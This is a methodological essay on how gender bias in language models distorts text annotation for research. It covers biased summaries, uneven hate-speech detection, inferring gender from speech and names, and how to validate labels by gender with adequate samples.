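Some researchers have a model summarise long documents before people or another model code them. If the summaries leave out different things for women and men, the results will be wrong even if the coding is perfect. *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this with records of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped version of each record and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models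 then summarised both versions with six different length limits.

Llama 3's summaries did not differ significantly by gender in sentiment, topics or individual words, but those of Google's Gemma did. Across all its summaries, Gemma used 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women and 8 percent more about mental health. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Two older models, BART and T5, showed some smaller differences.

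A researcher who coded Gemma's summaries for delirium would count that man and miss the woman, although their records were identical. Checking the codes against the summaries would not reveal the problem, because the codes would match the summaries. Searching for invented diagnoses would not reveal it either. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in almost 1.6 million checks, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out.

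Gemma and Llama 3 both date from 2024, so these results may not apply to their successors. Only one of the two models had the problem, even though they were similar in size and age.

### Hate speech against women

Studies of online abuse often compare how much hate different groups receive, so a model needs to label hate against each group by the same standard. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with versions about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

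The four models tested in September 2026, all from Chinese developers, had balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 9 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash and close to zero for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Research in 2021 had found a similar weakness in fine-tuned classifiers.

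Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their labels. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. In 22 of its 30 misses, Hy4 described the statement about women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when explaining its label for at least one other group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its label.

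Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gaps. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants when given the definition, which doesn't mention immigration status.

A study that used Hy4 to compare misogyny with racism would undercount misogyny. The experiment is less informative about comparisons of abuse against women with abuse against men, because HateCheck has no versions about men.

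Models can also label harmless sentences as hateful. Jin et al. (2025) found that hate speech detectors gave higher scores merely because a sentence mentioned certain groups, and that they often confused hatefulness with negative emotion. In Wang and Song's data, most differences of this kind disappeared when they compared sentences that were identical except for the group mentioned. The full benchmark also includes sentences with reclaimed slurs, but only for some of the groups. The models often labelled these sentences hateful.

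*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, nine of them defined by gender. Hate scores for the gender groups were among the more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.31 for groups defined by education. But across all groups, the average score for the same hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool.

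### When a different label is correct

Wang and Song count each of these misses as an error because HateCheck assigns the same label to all seven versions of a template. This is debatable for some sentences. For example, one template is a threat to murder "that woman" or "that trans person". "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, so the threat may have nothing to do with her gender. Someone who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the victim's identity, which is some evidence that identity is the motive. A careful human coder might also label the two threats differently. But this argument doesn't justify missing "Women are just so sickening", as Hy4 also did.

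Whether a label should change depends on the codebook. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic comments with two definitions of sexism. One was gender-neutral, and the other covered only sexism against women, as did the human annotators' instructions. With the women-only definition, the model produced about 13 percent fewer false positives and found almost the same share of the sexist comments. Under that definition, an insult to women should lose its "sexist" label when a researcher changes "women" to "men". A swap test would count that change as bias even though the model followed its instructions. Under the gender-neutral definition, the label should usually stay the same.

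Human judgement doesn't always show whether a label should change when the gender is swapped. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), two annotators independently marked sexism in parliamentary speeches, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.34). People who agree so little about the original speeches are unlikely to provide a reliable standard for the swapped ones. The problem is smaller for a concept like anger, because "She shouted at the clerk" and "He shouted at the clerk" report the same behaviour.

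A measurement can be invalid even if the label stays the same when gender changes. Before comparing the summaries of care records, Rickman tested three sentiment tools on records that differed only in gender. One tool scored the two versions differently, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed, but their scores for the summaries correlated at only 0.09, so at least one of them was probably a poor measure of sentiment in care records.

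A swap test also misses errors that come from the rest of the text. Suppose newspapers mention children more often in articles about women ministers, and a model treats this as a sign of emotion. Both versions of a swapped article would still mention the children, so the labels would match. But a study using those labels would overstate how often the press portrays women as emotional. For the same reason, the test that Relins and colleagues ran on police reports could not detect errors linked to differences in what officers write about women and men.

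Results from templates are especially hard to apply to a real corpus. A template usually contains one gendered word, while a long article may contain dozens, and Jentzsch and Turan measured larger effects when they swapped more words. But a longer text also usually gives the model more evidence about the concept, which may leave less room for stereotypes. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test, score differences tended to be slightly larger for sentences with no emotion words.

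In real texts, changing a name can affect a label even when the gender stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, therefore included a test that replaced a name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". The test measures how much the output changes for reasons other than gender.

Some texts also make no sense when the gender is swapped. *EQUITRIAGE* left out pregnancies and conditions such as prostate problems, and Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts. These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean the results do not cover some of the texts in which gender matters most.

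## Can a language model supply the gender variable itself?

To run a gender swap test, a researcher must know whose gender to swap, but many corpora do not record gender. Researchers then infer it from names, pronouns or style, and a language model can do this for thousands of texts in an afternoon. Its inferences are reliable when a text shows gender directly, as with "she" or "he", and poor when the model has to guess from how someone speaks.

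### How wrong guesses mix the groups

Wrong guesses put people in the wrong group, so the people labelled women include some men, the people labelled men include some women, and the two groups look more alike than they are. Let w be the share of people labelled women who really are women, and m the share of people labelled men who really are men. If the wrong guesses are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, then

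measured gap = (w + m − 1) × true gap

The same loss occurs when an anger label is the explanatory variable, and it can be large even with an accurate tool if one group is small. Suppose a forum has 900 men and 100 women, and a tool labels 95 percent of each group correctly. It labels 95 women and 45 men as women, so w is 0.68, while m is 0.99. The measured gap would be about two thirds of the true gap.

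*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) tests a tool that guesses gender from usernames on a site for programmers. The researchers sampled 440 usernames to match their full data set, which was 80 percent male, 10 percent female and 10 percent unknown. Human judges agreed with the tool on 84 percent overall but disagreed on 18 of the 44 usernames it had labelled female. The researchers examined those 18 and found that the tool had been right about nine. Up to about a fifth of the usernames labelled female may therefore have belonged to men, and the human judges' labels were a poor standard for identifying them.

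### Guessing from speeches

*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) tested whether models could guess a speaker's gender from words alone. Its data set, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 European Parliament speeches in 24 languages to the speakers' votes. The researchers took each member's gender from the pronouns in their English Wikipedia article and checked unclear cases by hand. They gave five models 1,548 speeches and asked for "Male" or "Female", a confidence score and a reason. The prompt offered no option for speeches that didn't show the speaker's gender.

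The models identified the speaker's gender correctly 60 to 65 percent of the time. Men gave 59 percent of the speeches, so a program that always answered "male" would have been right 59 percent of the time. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, labelled 71.1 percent of women as men and 18.4 percent of men as women. The other error rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Gemini's are given as ranges because its published scores are slightly inconsistent. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

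| Model | Accuracy | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | Share of a true gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 71% | 18% | 14% |
| Mistral Large | 63.6% | 64% | 17% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2% | 50–55% | 21–24% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.3% | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 29% | 46% | 25% |

Only about 52 percent of the speakers that LLaMA labelled as women were women. If women in the Parliament voted for a proposal 10 points more often than men, a study using LLaMA's labels would typically find a gap of 1.4 points.

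Yang and colleagues conclude that the models consistently favour "male". This is true of LLaMA, Mistral and Gemini, but GPT-4o and Claude made more mistakes about men than about women. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), an older experiment, also found errors in this direction. GPT-3.5 attributed many stereotypically masculine sentences to girls or women, and in nine of ten runs it chose a female writer for a sentence whose author had drawn himself as a boy.

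Gender is hard to infer from parliamentary speech. Yang and colleagues note that programs usually exceed 80 percent accuracy on blogs and news articles, and the classifier that Bidewell and colleagues trained on Truth Social posts also did far better than these models. But that classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising individual politicians, which would not help with the anonymous authors whose gender a researcher most needs to infer.

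The models' confidence scores were not a good guide either. Gemini labelled one French-speaking woman as a man with maximum confidence. Its explanation attributed the masculine words *heureux* and *tous* to her, but neither appears in her speech as printed in the paper.

The five models came out between September 2024 and April 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Current models may well score higher, particularly in languages where adjectives reveal a speaker's gender. But an English speech about the budget may contain no evidence of the speaker's gender for any model to use.

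### Finding the model's own stereotype

The speeches contained so little evidence of the speaker's gender that the models relied on assumptions about how women and men talk. Mistral labelled a man as a woman, with full confidence, when he spoke for the Parliament's women's rights committee. LLaMA labelled a woman as a man after she reported on the EU's accounts.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ParlAI Vote*, looked for such patterns in the reasons GPT-4o gave for 792 confident but wrong guesses. The model had made only about 600 errors in total on the original test set, so these cases must include other speeches. GPT-4o cited an "assertive" style, which it associated with men, in explaining 515 of the errors, and an "emotional" style, which it associated with women, in explaining 183. The topics were similarly divided.

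| Topic in the explanation | Wrongly labelled male | Wrongly labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 145 | 31 |
| Geopolitical | 63 | 5 |
| Human rights | 3 | 65 |
| Women's rights | 0 | 33 |

These counts cover only errors, so they don't show how often the same cue led to a correct guess. If men give most speeches on economics, guessing "male" for such a speech would usually be right. A model's explanation may also differ from what produced its answer. Still, all 33 errors involving women's rights were in the same direction, as were 65 of the 68 involving human rights.

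Such errors make some studies circular. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether women and men in a parliament speak about different topics. Women and men each give 1,000 speeches, and each group gives 300 about economics, so both discuss it equally often. The researcher uses a model that guesses "male" for 90 percent of men's economic speeches and 70 percent of women's. For all other speeches, it guesses "male" for 50 percent of men's and 30 percent of women's. Its accuracy is 60 percent, about the same as LLaMA's.

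| | Labelled male | Labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Economic speeches | 480 | 120 |
| Other speeches | 560 | 840 |
| Share about economics | 46% | 12.5% |

The study would report that men speak about economics nearly four times as often as women. The gap comes entirely from the model's association of economics with men, and it would look convincing because many readers already expect it. The formula for shrinking gaps does not apply here because it requires wrong guesses to be unrelated to the outcome. When the model uses the outcome as a cue for guessing gender, its errors can create a gap.

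Yang and colleagues read 200 of GPT-4o's most confident errors and found that it tended to label far-left members "female" and conservatives "male", so its labels would distort comparisons of women and men by party as well as by topic. They would also distort comparisons of how emotionally women and men speak.

Keeping only a classifier's confident guesses may not help. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) reports that a classifier was more confident about authors whose social networks were mostly their own gender, because those authors used more gendered language. A study of online friendship that dropped the uncertain cases would lose many people with mixed networks and overstate how separately women and men socialise.

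Removing names and pronouns from a text doesn't remove these cues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that models predicted the gender of applicants to a medical residency programme with 63 percent accuracy from their letters, even after researchers had replaced every name and gendered pronoun with a female one. Accuracy was still 60 percent after the researchers hid the most revealing adjectives, verbs and nouns. The signal was weak, with an average F1 of 57 percent across the two genders, but it came from how the letter writers described women and men. A researcher who inferred gender from that signal could not then use the labels to study how letters describe women and men.

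### Can training fix the guesses?

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by fine-tuning LLaMA and Mistral on 5,000 speeches labelled with the speaker's correct gender. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 60.0 to 60.7 percent, but its F1 score for women fell from 37 to 20. Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.6 to 61.8 percent and its F1 score for women from 45 to 32. These scores imply that the fine-tuned LLaMA recognised only about 12 percent of the women, compared with 29 percent before.

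The likely reason is that training rewards correct guesses, and when a speech reveals little about gender, the safest guess is the larger group, in this case men, who gave 55 percent of the speeches in the training data. The experiment covered two models and one training method, so a different method, such as one that penalises errors about women more heavily, might work better. That could balance the errors between women and men, but it would not make the speeches reveal more about gender.

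### Telling the model the speaker's gender

Researchers who already know each speaker's gender might include it in the prompt when they ask a model to label something else. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects vote prediction. They gave each model the debate topic and a speech, and asked it to vote for or against as if it were the member who gave the speech. They then added a sentence stating the member's gender, which was correct in some runs and swapped in others. In the remaining runs, they called every member male or every member female. The table gives the percentage of votes each model predicted correctly.

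| Model | No gender | True | Swapped | All male | All female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 67.1 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Mistral Large | 75.4 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.6 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 |

All five models did worst when the prompt labeled everyone female, though for GPT-4o the difference was negligible. Only LLaMA and Mistral did best when it labeled everyone male. For these two, the all-female prompt mainly worsened predictions of votes against a proposal. They may associate women with being more agreeable, but the experiment did not test this.

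Together, the "true" and "swapped" runs present each speech once as a man's and once as a woman's, and so do the "all male" and "all female" runs. Both pairs should therefore have the same average accuracy, apart from random variation. For Claude, the averages are 82.1 and 79.9 percent. This 2.2-point mismatch is not much smaller than the 3.1 points between "all male" and "all female", so something other than gender probably differed between the runs. For LLaMA and Mistral, the mismatch is at most 1 point, and accuracy was 4.3 and 7.2 points lower when every speaker was presented as female, so the evidence of an effect is more convincing. For Gemini and GPT-4o, the table provides no good evidence of an effect.

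Giving the models the member's true gender also did little to improve their predictions. Three of them predicted votes slightly better without it, and Claude did as well with the swapped labels as with the true ones. The accuracy of LLaMA and GPT-4o fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when they had only the topic and the member's gender, so the useful information was in the speech. Researchers who use a model to label stance therefore gain little from including the speaker's gender in the prompt, and doing so may introduce a bias.

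### When the text gives no evidence

One way to avoid forced guesses is to let the model abstain. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with three current models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote short texts about 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles. For each person, they made matching texts with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated name typical of the same region and gender.

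Some texts gave no information about the person's gender, job, age or country, only a detail such as joining a choir. The researchers told the models to use only what a text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that they could not determine the label. For gender, GPT-5.6 Luna abstained 67.7 percent of the time, Claude 86.3 percent and Gemini 93.4 percent. In the remaining cases, the models inferred gender from names, including those of fictional people.

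Wang and Song count these answers as errors, though a name is part of the text and "Sheryl" arguably implies a woman. A codebook can settle this by stating whether names count as evidence. The models followed neither rule consistently, however, and small changes in the prompt made GPT-5.6 Luna guess more. Its abstention rate fell to 49.8 percent when the researchers warned that they would check the labels against experts' and remove inaccurate annotators, and to 51.2 percent when they offered a bonus for specific answers. The same bonus raised Claude's abstention rate from 86.3 to 92.9 percent and barely changed Gemini's.

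The models' use of names to label gender differed from their use of memory for other facts. When a text carried a celebrity's name but mentioned no job, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percent of the time. It never did so when the text carried an unrelated control name, and the other two models never did so with either name. Of the occupations, ages and countries that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without evidence, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so checking the labels against Wikipedia would have turned up very few errors. But a text about an ordinary person with the same name would have received the celebrity's occupation.

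For a corpus about well-known people, a model's memory of them could be an advantage. When the models identified a celebrity, they gave the person's gender correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini also identified 14 to 20 percent of the unrelated control names as specific people, so this approach is safe only when the researcher already knows that the names belong to public figures. In that case, the researcher can usually check official pages too.

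### Masking and reminders

Names can also cause errors when a text does show gender. In another set of texts, pronouns indicated the person's gender, but GPT-5.6 Luna labelled it correctly only 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.8 percent for Claude and 100 percent for Gemini. Wang and Song replaced each name with a neutral placeholder, a method called name masking that can also protect other labels. This left the pronouns as the only evidence of gender, and all three models labelled it correctly every time.

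A written reminder had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers told the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and that it should label only what the text said. Like masking, this stopped the model from supplying celebrities' occupations, but its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9 to 77.7 percent. Wang and Song attribute the drop to excessive caution, but abstentions rose by only 3.2 points. The other 5 points of the drop must be wrong labels, which rose from about 6 to 11 percent of answers.

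These texts were only a sentence or two long and usually mentioned one person. In a news article about several people, a model also has to match each "she" to the right person, and masking every name with the same placeholder could make that harder, so the 100 percent result is probably too optimistic for longer texts. Masking also can't help with author gender, since writers rarely refer to themselves as "he" or "she".

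### Guessing from names

When a corpus has names but no pronouns, most researchers use a tool built to infer gender from names. A typical tool checks a reference list, such as birth records, to see how many women and men have a given first name. If 77 percent of people named Leslie on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23 percent wrong.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared such labels with what 19,924 authors of social science articles reported about themselves. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for only 4.6 percent of them, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43 percent of Chinese women and 13 percent of Chinese men, so a study that used it to measure how often journals cite Chinese women would count nearly half of them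 as men. One reason is that Chinese names lose information when written in the Latin alphabet. A masculine name and a feminine name with different characters can both become "Zhang Wei".

Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, found similar differences among 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. Without nationality data, NamSor, the best of three tools, failed to correctly label 0.4 percent of European runners and 12.8 percent of Asian runners. Another tool, Gender API, labelled 12.1 percent of women as men but only 4.7 percent of men as women. A study using its labels would count 46 percent of the runners as women, when the true figure was 50 percent.

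Tools also give a confidence score for each label, and many researchers drop the labels with low scores. With a threshold of 90 percent, NamSor's error rate among the runners it labelled fell from 4.8 to 1.1 percent, but about a fifth of all runners lost their label. Since the tool did worst on Asian names, many of these runners were probably Asian. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) warns that excluding uninformative names changes who is in the data and therefore the results.

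Language models make a similar selection even without being given a threshold. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked models to label the gender of 10,000 Chinese first names written in Latin letters. They deliberately included many names that both women and men use, and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender of most people with that name.

| Tool | Names labelled | Correct among those labelled |
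|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% |

On the 735 names that both Claude and genderize.io labelled, each was right 85.4 percent of the time. Claude looks far more accurate overall because it labelled only the easier names. Gemini's lead over genderize.io was smaller on the names both labelled, but it was still more accurate, at 87.7 percent against 80.9. For 300 authors cited in political science journals, most of them with Western names, all the tools agreed with a human coder on at least 97 percent of the authors they labelled. The language models could also label dozens of authors whom genderize.io could not.

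Missing labels can distort a comparison even when every remaining label is right. Pipal and colleagues measured this for race, using North Carolina voters whose true race and age were on record. White voters in their sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the difference was 10.3 years when calculated from Claude's labels. Most of the extra 6 years came from Claude often answering "Unknown" for older Black voters, which left the labelled Black voters younger than Black voters as a whole. Nobody has run the same test for gender, but the same distortion could easily occur, since first names go in and out of fashion and a tool may recognise one generation's names better than another's.

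*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* argues that readers should not take name-based results seriously without self-reported data from the same setting. This rule is sensible for an international corpus, where error rates vary widely. It seems too strict for a corpus of, say, European names, where the marathon data suggest an error rate of a few percent at most. Even with such a corpus, self-reports from a few hundred people would show whether the errors differ between women and men.

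In some studies, the name itself is the right measure. If a researcher wants to know whether reviewers treat papers by authors with women's names differently, the relevant gender is the one reviewers infer from those names. Lockhart and colleagues recommend name-based tools for this kind of question but advise against them for questions about how people identify.

### People outside two categories

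Name-based tools return only "male" or "female", so genderize.io mislabelled all 139 non-binary scholars in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues. It mislabelled 57 percent of transgender scholars, but nearly all of those it mislabelled were also non-binary. The error rate for transgender men was 8 percent.

Non-binary scholars made up less than 1 percent of that survey, so mislabelling them would barely change an average for women or men, but it makes any finding about non-binary people impossible. Dropping uncertain names doesn't solve this because, as *Nonbinary Systems* (2020) explains, a study then either puts non-binary people in the wrong category or discards them.

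A language model can at least accept more categories. Wang and Song gave their models four gender labels and the option to abstain, but a model can record that someone is non-binary only if the text mentions it. The pronoun "they" isn't always enough, because it can also refer to several people or to someone whose gender the writer didn't know.

People's own reports are the only dependable source for their gender. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* recommends asking people where possible but acknowledges that this is not feasible for large historical collections. Researchers who have to infer gender can still be clear about what they measured. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) leaves 7.46 percent of 17,772 authorships as "unknown" and describes the remaining labels as classifications of names, not observations of anyone's identity.

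## How can a researcher find gender bias in a measurement before using it?

Gender-linked errors vary so much between models, concepts and corpora that a researcher has to measure them on texts from the study itself. Published bias scores don't help much because, as van der Wal and colleagues point out, there is little or no evidence that some widely used scores correlate with each other or with the harm a model causes in practice. The researcher first settles the codebook, then has people label a sample of texts for each gender and computes the model's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately for women and men. The researcher then repeats the calculation with other prompts and models.

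### Fixing the codebook

A codebook that works for trained coders may be too vague for a model. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders, who had trained together, reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled difficult cases in discussions that nobody wrote down, and a model doesn't have that information either.

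Tai and Li propose an audit to find such gaps. The researcher runs the model on a development sample of hand-labelled texts, finds the categories with the worst errors, and reads five to ten texts behind each common error. If the codebook rule clearly supports the human label, the model's label is wrong, and if it clearly supports the model's label, the human label is doubtful. The researcher edits the codebook only where the rule is unclear, then tests the new version on other texts.

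When Llama 3.3 70B applied a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, it gave the label "assassination" to 30 percent of the events that coders had put under "other". The codebook allowed that label whenever a body had bullet wounds, even without evidence that the killers had singled out the victim. Tai and Li changed the codebook to require such evidence and wrote clearer rules for "other", and the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new texts. The model now reproduces the coders' labels better, but the new definition could still be wrong.

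The audit did not involve gender, but a researcher could adapt it by reading the errors on women's and men's texts separately. If a codebook for anger doesn't mention sarcasm, the model will probably make more errors on texts by whichever gender uses more sarcasm. The researcher also has to repeat the audit after changing models. One rule that Tai and Li wrote to fix errors by Google's Gemma in one category raised Gemma's F1 score for that category by 0.04 but lowered Llama's by 0.03.

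### Does the model use the definition?

Even a clear definition may have little effect on the labels a model assigns. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching definitions to the wrong labels. In a codebook on protests, for example, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". A model that follows the definitions should then label marches as rallies.

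| Texts | Model | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral 7B | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| US protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party platforms | Mistral 7B | 3.2% | 30.3% |
| Party platforms | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 49.5% |

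The remaining answers matched neither version or were unusable. The Mistral figures are averages over ten rearrangements of 1,000 texts each, while the Llama figures come from one rearrangement of 200 texts.

Fine-tuning two smaller models on the original human labels made them keep the original meanings more often in all six comparisons, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but follow the reassigned definitions reliably more often in only one. Worked examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the reassigned definitions, Mistral's F1 score against the new meanings rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

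The test is extreme, because a researcher's definition usually narrows a word's ordinary meaning without contradicting it. Even a human coder who found the definition of a march under "rally" might assume it was a typing error. The models are also small or date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But the result shows that a model can score well with a codebook without using its definitions.

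A model that relies on a label instead of the researcher's definition may apply gendered associations it learned in training. Suppose a codebook defines "aggressive" as making threats or insults. If the model's training texts called women aggressive for interrupting more often than they did men, it may label a woman's interruption aggressive and a man's not, although neither fits the codebook's definition.

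Models also differ in what they treat as sexist. In an example from *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025), someone explains a woman's complaint by saying she must be on her period. GPT-3 classified this as not sexist, while its successor, GPT-3.5, classified it as sexist. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, too often labelled religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, even when the prompt included the definition the Arabic-speaking annotators had used.

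*Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) warns that classifiers can also misclassify posts that challenge sexism as sexist. If women write most of those posts, a study using such a classifier would overstate how much sexism women post.

Definitions have some effect on how models label text. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then compared the answers with the definitions used in six data sets. Models whose answers were closer to a data set's definition tended to label that data set more accurately. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning corrected only 34.8 percent of the errors that models made when given only the task's name. Definitions borrowed from other data sets also shifted the labels, but the models' stated confidence did not fall, so a confidence score is unlikely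 to reveal that a definition doesn't match the data set.

A researcher can run two cheap checks before paying for hand labels. The first is to prompt the model to define the concept and compare its definition with the codebook's. The second, which Tai and Li used, is to replace the concept's name in the prompt with a code such as "L001" and keep the definition. If many of the model's labels change, the model was relying on the name. If they change more for women's texts than for men's, the name probably carries a gender association.

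### Drawing the sample

Once the codebook and prompt are final, the researcher draws a new sample. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) rules out using validation texts to improve the prompt, because this can make the model look more accurate than it is.

The sample should come from the study's own corpus and contain equal numbers of texts for women and men. If women wrote 20 percent of the posts, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 200 posts by women. In a study of author gender, the annotators should not see who wrote each text, because their stereotypes could then affect the gold labels.

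*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) recommends hand-labelling texts before building a classifier, because the hand labels may already answer the question. With 1,000 hand-labelled posts per gender, about 20 percent of them angry, a researcher can measure the gap between genders in the share of angry posts to within about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be clear without a classifier.

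Rare concepts are harder to check because a random sample contains few examples. *What Majority Labels Hide* used a small Llama model to find comments that were likely to be sexist. These made up 41.9 percent of the sample but only 16.8 percent of the full collection. Sampling this way saves work, but it can distort the error rates.

In the earlier anger example, the model had a TPR of 0.85 for men's posts and 0.70 for women's. If the researcher hand-labels 500 posts that the model classified as angry and 500 that it classified as calm for each gender, the sample will contain too few of the angry posts that the model missed, because the model classified far more of the corpus as calm. The TPR would appear to be 0.94 for men and 0.91 for women, hiding most of the difference. To recover the correct rates, the researcher has to weight each post by the number of posts it represents in the corpus.

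### Why the overall rate is not enough

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open models with 7 billion parameters (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tweet-labelling tasks, including hate speech, emotion and stance on abortion. Zephyr's estimate of the share of hate speech in one set of tweets was 43.0 percent, which matched the true figure. But it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 percent of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out. On the same tweets, Mistral's estimate was 75.2 percent and Qwen2.5's was 70.6 percent.

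Kotte did not test whether the errors differed by gender, but even a model whose overall estimate is accurate can misstate the gap between women and men. Zephyr's errors cancel only when about 43 percent of the tweets are hateful. Suppose women wrote 35 percent of the tweets, and that 30 percent of women's tweets and 50 percent of men's were hateful. With the same error rates for both genders, Zephyr would report 37 percent for women and 46 percent for men. The overall estimate would still be 43 percent, but the gap would shrink from 20 points to 9.

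Errors that differ by gender can also cancel in the overall rate, so a researcher needs the TPR and the FPR for each gender.

### How many texts are enough?

The TPR depends only on texts that have the property, so a large sample can contain surprisingly little information about it. If n is the number of angry posts by each gender in the sample, the difference in TPR, measured in standard errors, is

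z = (TPR for men − TPR for women) / √[(TPR for men × (1 − TPR for men) + TPR for women × (1 − TPR for women)) / n]

When anger appears in 20 percent of posts, 200 labelled posts per gender contain about 40 angry ones. With TPRs of 0.85 and 0.70, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.092. The difference is therefore only 1.6 standard errors, short of the roughly 2 that researchers usually require. The table also shows the result for the FPRs in the same example, which are 0.10 for men and 0.05 for women.

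| Labelled posts per gender | Angry posts per gender | Difference in TPR | Difference in FPR | Difference in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 1.6 standard errors | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 600 | 120 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With 200 posts per gender, a researcher would have about a 37 percent chance of detecting the difference in true positive rate. About 600 posts per gender would raise this chance to 80 percent.

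The last column shows the result of a more sensitive test. The researcher scores each false positive as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct label as 0, then averages the scores for each gender. The difference between the two averages is the false gap, here 7 points. This test needs fewer posts because every post contributes to it. But misses and false positives can cancel out in the average, as they did for Zephyr, so the researcher still needs to check the separate rates.

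The errors may differ by gender even when the difference is not statistically significant. With 200 posts per gender, the 95 percent interval for the difference in TPR would run from about −3 to 33 points. It is more useful to check whether the sample could rule out an error as large as the study's finding. With 1,000 posts per gender, the margin on the difference in average error is about 3 points. If that difference were near zero, the model's errors would be unlikely to explain a measured gap of 7 points.

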